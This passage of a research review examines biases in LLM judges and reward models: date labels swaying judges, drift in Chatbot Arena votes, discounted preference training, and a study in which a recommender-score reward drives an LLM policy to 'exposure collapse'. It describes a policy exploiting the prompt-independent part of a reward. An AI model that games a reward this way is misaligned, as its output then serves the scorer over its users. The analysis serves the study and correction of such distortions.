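| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 31 | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 29 | 57% | 5% |
| Llama 70B | 37 | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift, 71 points on stories. The story labelled 2025 won about 85% of the time, yet the judge never mentioned the date, so someone reading a judge's reasons would miss most of this bias. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when judging explanations and still shifted by more than 30 points, so mentioning it did not prevent the bias.

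With only 100 pairs per test, a 30-point shift has a margin of error of at least nine points. For comparison, labels giving the author's gender in the same study moved the results by between −6 and +4 points, with no consistent direction. Most of the date effects are far outside that range, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's 9-point shift on stories is not. In the earlier paper, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by only 4 points on stories, though by 16 on explanations. The judges also tended to favour texts labelled as the work of an older author, so they were not marking down everything described as old.

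The date labels were extreme, however. Reddit did not exist until 2005, and a judge may be suspicious of an explanation, dated 1950, of a modern device. Results from a 75-year gap are also weak evidence of how a judge would treat answers from 2023 and 2025, the comparison that matters more in practice.

### When a newer date is a good reason

A date is useful evidence when a text's accuracy depends on when it was written and the judge can't check the facts. An explanation of genetics from 1950 predates the discovery of DNA's structure, so a cautious judge might reasonably prefer a newer one. A story doesn't become less well written with age, so the shifts on stories are clearer evidence of bias than the shifts on explanations.

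Research on search shows that the value of a recent date depends on the question. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a search system for scientific papers that sorts queries into current, survey-like and foundational ones, so that it favours new papers more for some queries than for others. Some versions of its date-based ranking still made the results much worse, which the researchers attribute to poorly chosen weights rather than to the dates themselves.

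In other cases, recency doesn't help. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested whether newer papers are better suggestions for what a review article should cite. The researchers gave each candidate a recency score of −log(y + 1), where y is the number of years between its publication and the review's, and blended this score with a content-based ranking at many different weights. The blend generally found fewer of the papers that the reviews cited. A score based on citation counts also made the results worse, so neither newness nor popularity helped to choose among papers on similar subjects.

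*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on questions about legislation, including some about the law before an amendment, for which the older text is the correct one. Scores were on average 0.04 to 0.06 higher for questions about the law after October 2014 than for questions about earlier law. With web search, the gap grew to 0.20–0.24. The researchers conclude that the advantage for questions about recent law comes mainly from what the search returns, not from a bias in the models. A system can therefore favour recent material even if its judge or reward model does not.

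### Dates in search results

Some search systems use language models as rerankers, which sort retrieved passages by relevance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models on 129 queries from two standard search collections. Each model first ranked 100 passages without dates. The researchers then put an invented publication date at the start of every passage and had the model rank them again. The average date of the top ten became newer for every model, with shifts ranging from 0.8 years for Qwen2.5 72B to 4.78 years for Llama 3 8B. One passage moved 95 places.

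The way the researchers assigned the dates makes these figures hard to interpret. They dated the passage that had ranked first 1926, the next one 1927, and so on down to the hundredth, which they dated 2025. The top ten therefore started with the ten oldest dates, and any passage that replaced one of them had to be newer. Since each passage's year was 1925 plus its original rank,

rise in the top ten's average year = average original rank of the new top ten − 5.5

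The right-hand side depends only on how much the ranking changed, whatever the reason. A rise of 4.78 years means the average original rank went from 5.5 to about 10.3, which would happen if the passages in 10th and 58th place swapped. A model that ignored the dates but ranked the passages slightly differently the second time would also produce a rise.

Fang and colleagues point to a wider pattern, in which the top of the list became newer, the bottom became older and the middle hardly changed. But random reshuffling would produce this pattern too, because passages at either end can only move towards the middle. Larger models generally changed their rankings less, which could mean that dates influence them less or just that they rank more consistently.

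The second ranking started from the order the first had produced, and the model worked through it ten passages at a time, so a passage could have moved even without added dates. Fang and colleagues report no control that would separate the effect of the dates from this reshuffling. They could have run the second ranking without dates, or assigned the dates at random, so that reshuffling alone would leave the average year of the top ten unchanged over many queries.

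They also tested the models on pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, they dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, then asked again. The choice flipped in 25% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 21% for Llama 3 70B, 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and 9% for Qwen2.5 72B. This is better evidence because the passages and their order stayed the same and only the dates were added. However, the model's first choice always got the older date, so every flip counted as a preference for newer text. Giving both passages the same date would show how often the extra words alone change a choice. The label-swapping experiment avoids this problem because a flip unrelated to the dates is as likely to favour the older label as the newer one.

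### A judge trained on preferences

These experiments tested rerankers from 2023 and 2024 and judges from 2024 and 2025, but no reward models, so the results may not hold for reward models or for newer systems.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of a model trained on preference data. One of its four judges, Skywork-Critic-70B, learned from preference data to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The study used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The answers' citations included the year, and researchers had voted on which answer in each pair was better. The team modelled each choice from the differences between the two answers in length, content, and the number, variety and average age of their citations.

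Neither the researchers nor any of the model judges showed a significant preference based on the age of the cited work. The estimates leaned slightly towards older sources for the researchers and newer ones for the judges. About 80% of the citations were to work published after 2019, so the answers' sources may not have differed enough in age to reveal a modest preference.

Hou and colleagues also altered the years in reference lists, using a separate set of 169 pairs. In one answer from each pair, they replaced the years with either future years or random wrong years from the past. Both changes made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer, which suggests that the judges don't simply reward later dates. The drop was 2.7 to 9.2 points larger for wrong past years than for future years, which fits a mild preference for newer sources. The judges could also have found the past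 years more obviously wrong, for example when a paper about chatbots was dated 1987.

A reward model that scores single responses would be easier to test than a judge, because an experimenter could compare its scores for the same response under two dates, on questions where the date matters and on questions where it doesn't.

### Whether preferences move

The other source of recency problems is the age of the votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to look for changes in people's standards. They kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or choose "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage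 points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty and for changes to the website. It appeared among people who kept voting for at least a month, and those who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rose as better models became available, though they did not measure which other models each voter had used.

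Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. It probably changed by less than two points over those seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Ratings and thumbs therefore probably age faster than pairwise choices. A developer who pooled thumbs from both years would overrate the answers that people judged in 2023, when standards were lower. A reward model trained on the pooled data could favour an older style, the reverse of a recency bias.

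Ratings can be corrected for this kind of drift. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this change reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A stable ranking of models does not prove that all of voters' tastes are stable. Voters could tire of words like "delve" or of long bulleted lists without changing which of two models they usually prefer. Chen and colleagues could not check for such changes because the voting records they used contain no text.

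### Discounting old comparisons

If pairwise preferences do change, a developer can give older ones less weight, as recommender systems do with old clicks. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, worked out how to do this for preference training. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward of a response can change over time. The developer wants the rewards at the present time, T, but all the data are older. Fitting separate rewards for every past moment would leave little data for each, so the method fits only the current rewards and discounts older comparisons:

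loss = −Σ δ^(T − t − 1) × log P(recorded choice, given the current rewards)

Here t is the time step at which someone made the choice, and δ is a discount between 0 and 1, unrelated to γ, the exponent that describes how training sharpens a policy. Choices from the latest step count in full. With δ at 0.95, a choice made 20 steps earlier counts 36% as much, and one made 50 steps earlier counts 8% as much. With δ at 1, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Son and colleagues apply the same weights to DPO.

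They also derive a suitable value of δ for a simplified class of policies:

δ = 1 − √(V / (dT))

V is an upper limit on how much preferences change in total, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. If a value of 0.95 suits a certain amount of change, four times as much change calls for 0.90. Halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data here, compared with four times as much for standard methods when preferences are fixed. The formula also assumes that the developer knows V, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

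Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with artificial preference changes. In one experiment, simulated raters answered survey questions as Americans would at the start of a 100-step period and as Germans, Japanese people or Brazilians would at the end. Ordinary DPO predicted the final preferences about 55% of the time, and the discounted version more than 60%. Adding the time step to the prompt, which resembles the example-age input that YouTube used, barely helped.

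In another experiment, one reward model labelled the data up to a certain step and another labelled it afterwards. In a third, the labels came first from a helpfulness score and then from a safety score. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and the discounted version was up to 20 points more accurate.

These experiments may favour discounting more than real data would. The test questions used only the newest preferences. The survey experiment kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 points between the two countries, and the switch between reward models reversed at least half of the labels. When it reversed 70% or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well. In the helpfulness and safety experiment, the researchers set δ from the step at which they made the switch. Their formula gives a δ of about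 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer would not know when, or whether, such a switch had happened.

When preferences did not change, the discounted version matched ordinary DPO, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm. Their test had 10,000 comparisons. With δ at 0.95 and data spread evenly over 100 steps, discounting leaves about as much statistical information as 3,850 equally weighted comparisons. That was evidently enough, but the loss would matter more in a smaller dataset or for a subject that raters seldom see.

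### Change, noise and fashion

Discounting older choices assumes that later ones are a better guide to what people want. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently people make the same choice when asked again. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. People made 60 choices per session, and the same six scenarios came up twice in every session. They departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when the scenario involved more trade-offs.

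The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. They sorted people by how consistent their answers were and by how much the decision rule implied by those answers changed between sessions. One type of model, a Bradley–Terry network, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session made more errors as time passed. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions, and the increase was smaller for the other participants.

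Two weeks is a short time for moral views to change, so much of this instability may be noise. A person who sometimes answers carelessly will be inconsistent and hard to predict even if their views never change. Other participants changed in a regular way, relying on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants could have been mentally tired or could have worked out what they thought mattered most. If they were tired, their earlier answers are the better guide, and discounting them would make the model worse. Researchers cannot tell the reason from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people why they chose as they did.

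A developer choosing δ for chatbot data faces the same problem. Suppose people make ten choices between styles A and B at each of 100 time steps. The percentages in the table are the estimated share of people who prefer A. The second column assumes that 70% preferred A until 20 steps ago and 30% have since. The third assumes that people are evenly split in the long run, but a passing fashion has led 70% to choose A in the last ten steps.

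| Discount δ | Lasting change (now 30%) | Passing fashion (normally 50%) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 62% | 52% | ±3 points |
| 0.95 | 44% | 58% | ±5 points |
| 0.8 | 30% | 68% | ±10 points |

Without a discount, the model still favours A long after most people have switched to B. With δ at 0.8, it follows the change almost perfectly, but it also treats nearly all of the fashion as a lasting preference, and its margin of error is more than three times as wide as without a discount. Training a policy makes the mistake worse. If A and B were equally likely to begin with and β is 0.1, a policy trained during the fashion would choose A 69% of the time without a discount and 96% of the time with δ at 0.95. After people lost interest in A, the policy would keep using A until the developer retrained the policy.

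Learning continuously doesn't remove the delay. *PREFER* (2026) simulated a system that summarises product reviews for each user and learns from feedback after every interaction. Its estimates still lagged when the simulated user's interests shifted. A version that chose review evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, probably because a system that keeps showing people what they used to want gets little evidence that their interests have changed.

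A single discount also treats every kind of preference alike. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, asks how far new preference data should override old data, and whether safety constraints should take priority over newer preferences. If the labels in the helpfulness-to-safety experiment had instead moved from safety to helpfulness, the same discount would have taught the policy to give up its safety preferences as readily as outdated preferences about phrasing. A developer could instead discount older comparisons about style but keep those about safety at full weight.

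Developers could also measure how much preferences have changed before choosing a discount. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of prompts and answers and having people judge them again at intervals. If the same people judged the set again a few days later, the number of changed judgments would show how much of the variation is noise. Another round a year later would show how much preferences had changed beyond that noise. A developer could then set δ to match, or leave it at 1 if preferences had not changed.

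## A recommender's scores used as a reward

Few experiments so far have isolated a popularity distortion in a learned reward and then followed its effect on a policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did both in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained a language model with a collaborative-filtering model's scores as the reward, and the language model's recommendations narrowed to fewer items. They then altered the scores to find out which part caused the narrowing.

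The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model that the researchers first fine-tuned to predict the next item in an Amazon shopper's history. The reward came from SASRec, a much smaller network trained on the same histories, which scores every item in the catalogue for a given user. The researchers kept SASRec frozen throughout training.

For each user, the policy proposed 16 items. The training method, called GRPO, converted each item's score into

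(score − average of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

and made items with positive values more likely. Adding a constant to all of one user's scores therefore changes nothing. Adding a constant to one item's score for every user makes the policy recommend that item more to everyone.

To test the policy, the researchers held out the last item in each user's history and measured the hit rate, the share of users for whom that item appeared among the top ten recommendations. They also counted how many distinct items the policy ranked first for at least one user. On Amazon's Beauty catalogue, with 7,819 items and 15,750 test users, reinforcement learning cut this count from 1,317 to 837, while the hit rate fell only from 8.51% to 8.43%. On Sports, with 10,052 items and 19,679 test users, the count fell from 840 to 169 and the hit rate from 4.73% to 4.18%.

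Li and colleagues call a fall of at least 30% in this count "exposure collapse". It differs from mode collapse in that users with different histories get the same recommendation. These policies identified each item by a code of several tokens. When each item instead had its own single token, the count still fell by 37% on Beauty and 64% on Sports.

The overall hit rate on Beauty held steady, but it fell from 3.46% to 3.15% among users whose held-out item was of middling popularity. On Sports, the rate for such users fell from 1.23% to 0.54%. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the narrowing, because training on random rewards left the count within 21 items of its starting value in every setting.

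### The part of the score that all users share

The researchers split the score of item i for user u into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i)

The item mean, m(i), is the item's average score over many users' histories, estimated from a sample of 4,000. The remainder, e(u, i), is this user's score minus that average. SASRec is trained to predict the next item, so its score is the logarithm of the item's predicted probability plus a constant for the user. The item mean is therefore an average log-probability, much like the typicality term in Zhang and colleagues' account of chat ratings, but for items in shopping histories instead of text.

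They then trained one policy on the item mean alone and another on the remainder alone. They also used SASRec to rank the catalogue without a policy.

| Source of the recommendations | Beauty: distinct first items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: distinct first items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Policy trained on the full score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
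| Policy trained on the item mean alone | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Policy trained on the remainder alone | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| SASRec ranking directly | 3,407 | 6.95% | 1,356 | 3.81% |

Training on the item mean alone left almost only a few universal favourites. The more weight the item mean had in the reward, the fewer distinct first items remained. On Beauty, there were 358 when its weight was doubled, 837 with the ordinary score, 1,349 when it was halved and 1,830 when it was removed. Correcting only the 1% of items with the highest means, which is 79 items on Beauty, recovered 27% to 44% of the gain from correcting them all.

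SASRec's own rankings are far more varied than those of the policy trained on its scores. A policy that maximised the score perfectly would give each user SASRec's top item and reproduce the 3,407, so the collapse comes from the way a real policy learns from the score. The experiments don't isolate the reason, but a likely one is that the part of the score that users share is easier to learn. Suppose a lotion scores 1 point above the other candidates for each of 100 users, while a beard oil scores 3 points above them for 20 users and 0.75 below for the other 80. The lotion scores higher for all 100 users. The beard oil's scores cancel out unless the policy learns to tell the two groups apart, although SASRec would rank the oil first for 20 users.

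When the researchers phased the correction in gradually, the policy ended up recommending fewer distinct items than under a constant correction of about the same average strength, which fits this explanation. Once a policy has narrowed, it rarely proposes the neglected items, so later rewards are unlikely to bring them back.

The item mean is only part of the cause, however. On Sports, the policy trained on the remainder still had fewer distinct first items than before reinforcement learning. In the version with one token per item, the number fell 43%, from 463 to 266, which is still a collapse by Li and colleagues' definition. They therefore call the item mean a contributor and do not estimate its share.

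SASRec was also a weaker recommender than the policy it was training, with a hit rate of 6.95% to the policy's 8.51% on Beauty, so some of the variety in its rankings may be error. But a single list ordered by item mean had a hit rate of only 1.30%, so the rest of the variety does carry information about individual users.

### Centring and standardising

Training on the remainder is also the first of two corrections that the researchers propose. They call it per-item centring, because it subtracts each item's mean from its score. The second, per-item standardisation, also divides the result by the standard deviation of that item's scores across users:

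centred reward = r(u, i) − m(i)

standardised reward = (r(u, i) − m(i)) / max(s(i), floor)

Here s(i) is the standard deviation, and the floor stops the division from inflating tiny differences for items that score almost the same for everyone.

Suppose item A has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and item B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the rewards for two users.

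| User | Raw score (A, B) | Centred (A, B) | Standardised (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5, 6 | 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 0.67 |
| Second | 7.5, 7 | −0.5, 3 | −0.5, 1 |

With raw scores, A ranks higher for both users. Centring ranks B higher for both, because B's scores vary more and so rise further above their mean. Standardising ranks A higher for the first user, who has an unusually strong preference for it, and B higher for the second. The advantage that centring gives to items with variable scores matters most on Sports, where items with low means tend to have more variable scores.

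The researchers compared their corrections with several alternatives. The table gives the results for the version with codes of several tokens.

| Training | Beauty: distinct first items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: distinct first items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| KL penalty ten times stronger | 847 | 8.43% | 192 | 4.26% |
| Popularity penalty | 1,377 | 8.52% | 349 | 4.47% |
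| Half of the item mean removed | 1,349 | 8.50% | 364 | 4.56% |
| Centred | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Standardised | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Raising the KL penalty's weight, β, from 0.001 to 0.01 made almost no difference. GRPO rescales rewards so that candidates typically differ by about 1, and under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring candidate by e^100. Even the stronger penalty therefore hardly restrains the policy. A much larger weight might have prevented the collapse, but only by keeping the policy near its starting point, which would also have limited how much it learned from the user-specific part of the score.

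Standardising each user's scores across the catalogue, a step borrowed from the recommender HiLaR, did not help either, and the count on Beauty fell further, to 699. GRPO already subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation for each user, so the step added only a cap on extreme scores. Unlike correcting each item's scores across users, correcting each user's scores across items mostly leaves the top-scoring item unchanged.

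The popularity penalty subtracts up to 3 points from an item's score, depending on how its number of past interactions ranks in the catalogue. On Beauty, the penalty left the policy with slightly more variety than at the start and no loss of accuracy. Removing half of the item mean did about as well. Either looks preferable to full centring here for a shop that only wants to avoid a collapse in variety. On Sports, both methods remained far below the starting count of 840, while standardising nearly doubled that count. The researchers tried only two strengths of the popularity penalty, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

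Standardising also ranked more distinct items first on Sports than SASRec's own rankings did (1,652 compared with 1,356). It therefore does more than recover the scorer's preferences. It rewards an item for suiting this user better than it suits other users, which is a different goal from recommending what the user is most likely to choose.

### Costs and limits

On Beauty, centring lowered the hit rate from 8.43% to 8.13%, or about 47 fewer hits among 15,750 users. The difference was statistically significant in all three repetitions. Standardising lowered the hit rate by 0.25 points, mostly because of users whose next item was very popular. Their hit rate fell from 15.6% with uncorrected rewards to 14.2% with standardised ones, while the rate for users whose next item was moderately popular rose from 3.15% to 4.01%. In the other three settings, both corrections matched or beat the uncorrected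 score on accuracy, though on Sports with multi-token codes neither returned the policy to the 4.73% it had before reinforcement learning.

The corrections also increased variety with three other scorers in place of SASRec, and with two other language models as the policy. But accuracy can fall much more than it did with SASRec. With one of the other scorers, standardising raised the number of distinct first items on Sports from 412 to 3,079 and cut the hit rate from 4.75% to 3.92%.

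All the policies were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and both datasets come from Amazon. The tests were also offline, on records that reflect what Amazon chose to show people, so only a live trial could show whether users prefer the broader recommendations.

Li and colleagues also point out that the item mean is not the same as popularity. The logarithm of an item's interaction count accounts for 38% of the variation in SASRec's item means on Beauty and 67% on Sports. The rest may come from errors in the scorer or from real appeal. A sunscreen that suits nearly everyone would have a high mean and a remainder close to zero for most users. Centring would therefore discard its merits along with any undeserved advantage, and the experiment does not separate the two.

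### The same split in a chat reward model

Li and colleagues tested only recommenders, so extending their result to chat reward models is an inference. In a chat reward model, the prompt takes the place of the user's history and the response takes the place of the item. The item mean then corresponds to the part of a response's reward that doesn't depend on the prompt, which would include any extra reward given for bulleted lists or familiar phrasing regardless of the question. If a policy learns this part most easily, it will put the same features into its answers to very different questions.

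In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from two of the datasets used to train an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. They calculated the gap between the model's scores for the two responses in each pair, first under the original prompt and then under randomly chosen prompts. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that much of the model's preference between two responses did not depend on the prompt.

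Mao and colleagues call the two parts prompt-free and prompt-related. They do not define the prompt-free part as a plain average over prompts, because a few extreme scores can dominate an average. In their example, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on those few prompts and 1 on all the others. The first has the higher average, about 1,000 to 1, but the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. They therefore look for the constant g that satisfies

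average over prompts of logistic(gap under the prompt − g) = 1/2

In the example, g is about −1, which correctly favours the second response. Subtracting g leaves the reward model with no overall preference between the two responses until it is given a prompt. Items in a catalogue can have the same problem, so a few users with extreme scores could distort the item mean as well.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored responses under their own prompts and under four unrelated ones. For six open reward models, an unrelated prompt lowered a response's score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt. The match between response and prompt had 4 to 18 times as large an effect as the response itself.

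The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose two answers score 5 and 4 under their own prompt and 1 and 0 under an unrelated one. The wrong prompt lowers each score by 4 points, but the gap between the scores is still 1. A reward model can therefore be very good at detecting irrelevant answers and still rank two relevant ones mainly by features unrelated to the question. A policy in training mostly produces relevant answers, so it learns mainly from the gaps between their scores.

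Several methods try to shrink the prompt-free part during training. Mao and colleagues postpone pairs with a large prompt-free gap and train first on the rest. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. *RRM* (2024) adds training pairs designed to counter what it calls context-free artifacts. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train with a measure of how well a separate network can reconstruct the prompt from the response. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. They leave this measure out for some pairs, because a safe refusal can look off-topic.

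*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a more direct method, which pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If only one answer has bullet points, the reward model learns to give no extra reward for bullet points when the content is irrelevant. It may still favour them when both answers are relevant, which is the case that matters most for training a policy.

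None of these methods copies the recommender correction, which leaves the scorer unchanged and subtracts an estimated mean from its output. The closest is *BiasReducer* (2026), which changes only the final layer of an existing reward model, but it targets attributes that the developer names in advance, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Mao and colleagues advise against using the prompt-related part directly as the score, because a reward may not be a simple sum of the two parts. The studies mainly measure the accuracy of their reward models and the quality of the resulting answers, not whether a policy's answers become more varied, so the link between the prompt-free part and repetition in chat models remains untested.

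Subtracting a mean could also remove real quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average reward, whereas the recommender correction subtracts each response's. This leaves the ranking of answers to any one prompt unchanged. But using the adjusted scores to pick the best 30% of answers across many prompts made the chosen answers less helpful for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages had contained useful information about which prompts had better answers. A response's average over prompts may likewise reflect clear writing, which helps in answering almost any question.

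Scores are also harder to average across prompts than across shoppers. SASRec can give a meaningful score to any lotion for any shopper, but an explanation of tax law is a bad answer to nearly every other question, so its average score over all prompts would mostly reflect that poor fit. The comparison with products works better for responses that suit many requests. A joke could answer "cheer me up", "tell me something funny" and a request for an opening to a speech, so a researcher could estimate its mean score over such prompts, subtract that mean from its reward and count how many different jokes the policy then tells.

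The analogy is even closer if the average is taken over users. A recommender scores an item for a particular person, whereas an ordinary reward model takes only the prompt and response as input and gives the same score whoever is asking. Its score is therefore equivalent to an item's mean across users, and subtracting that mean would leave a reward of zero for every response. Training on user-specific differences would require a reward model that also takes the user's preferences as an input.
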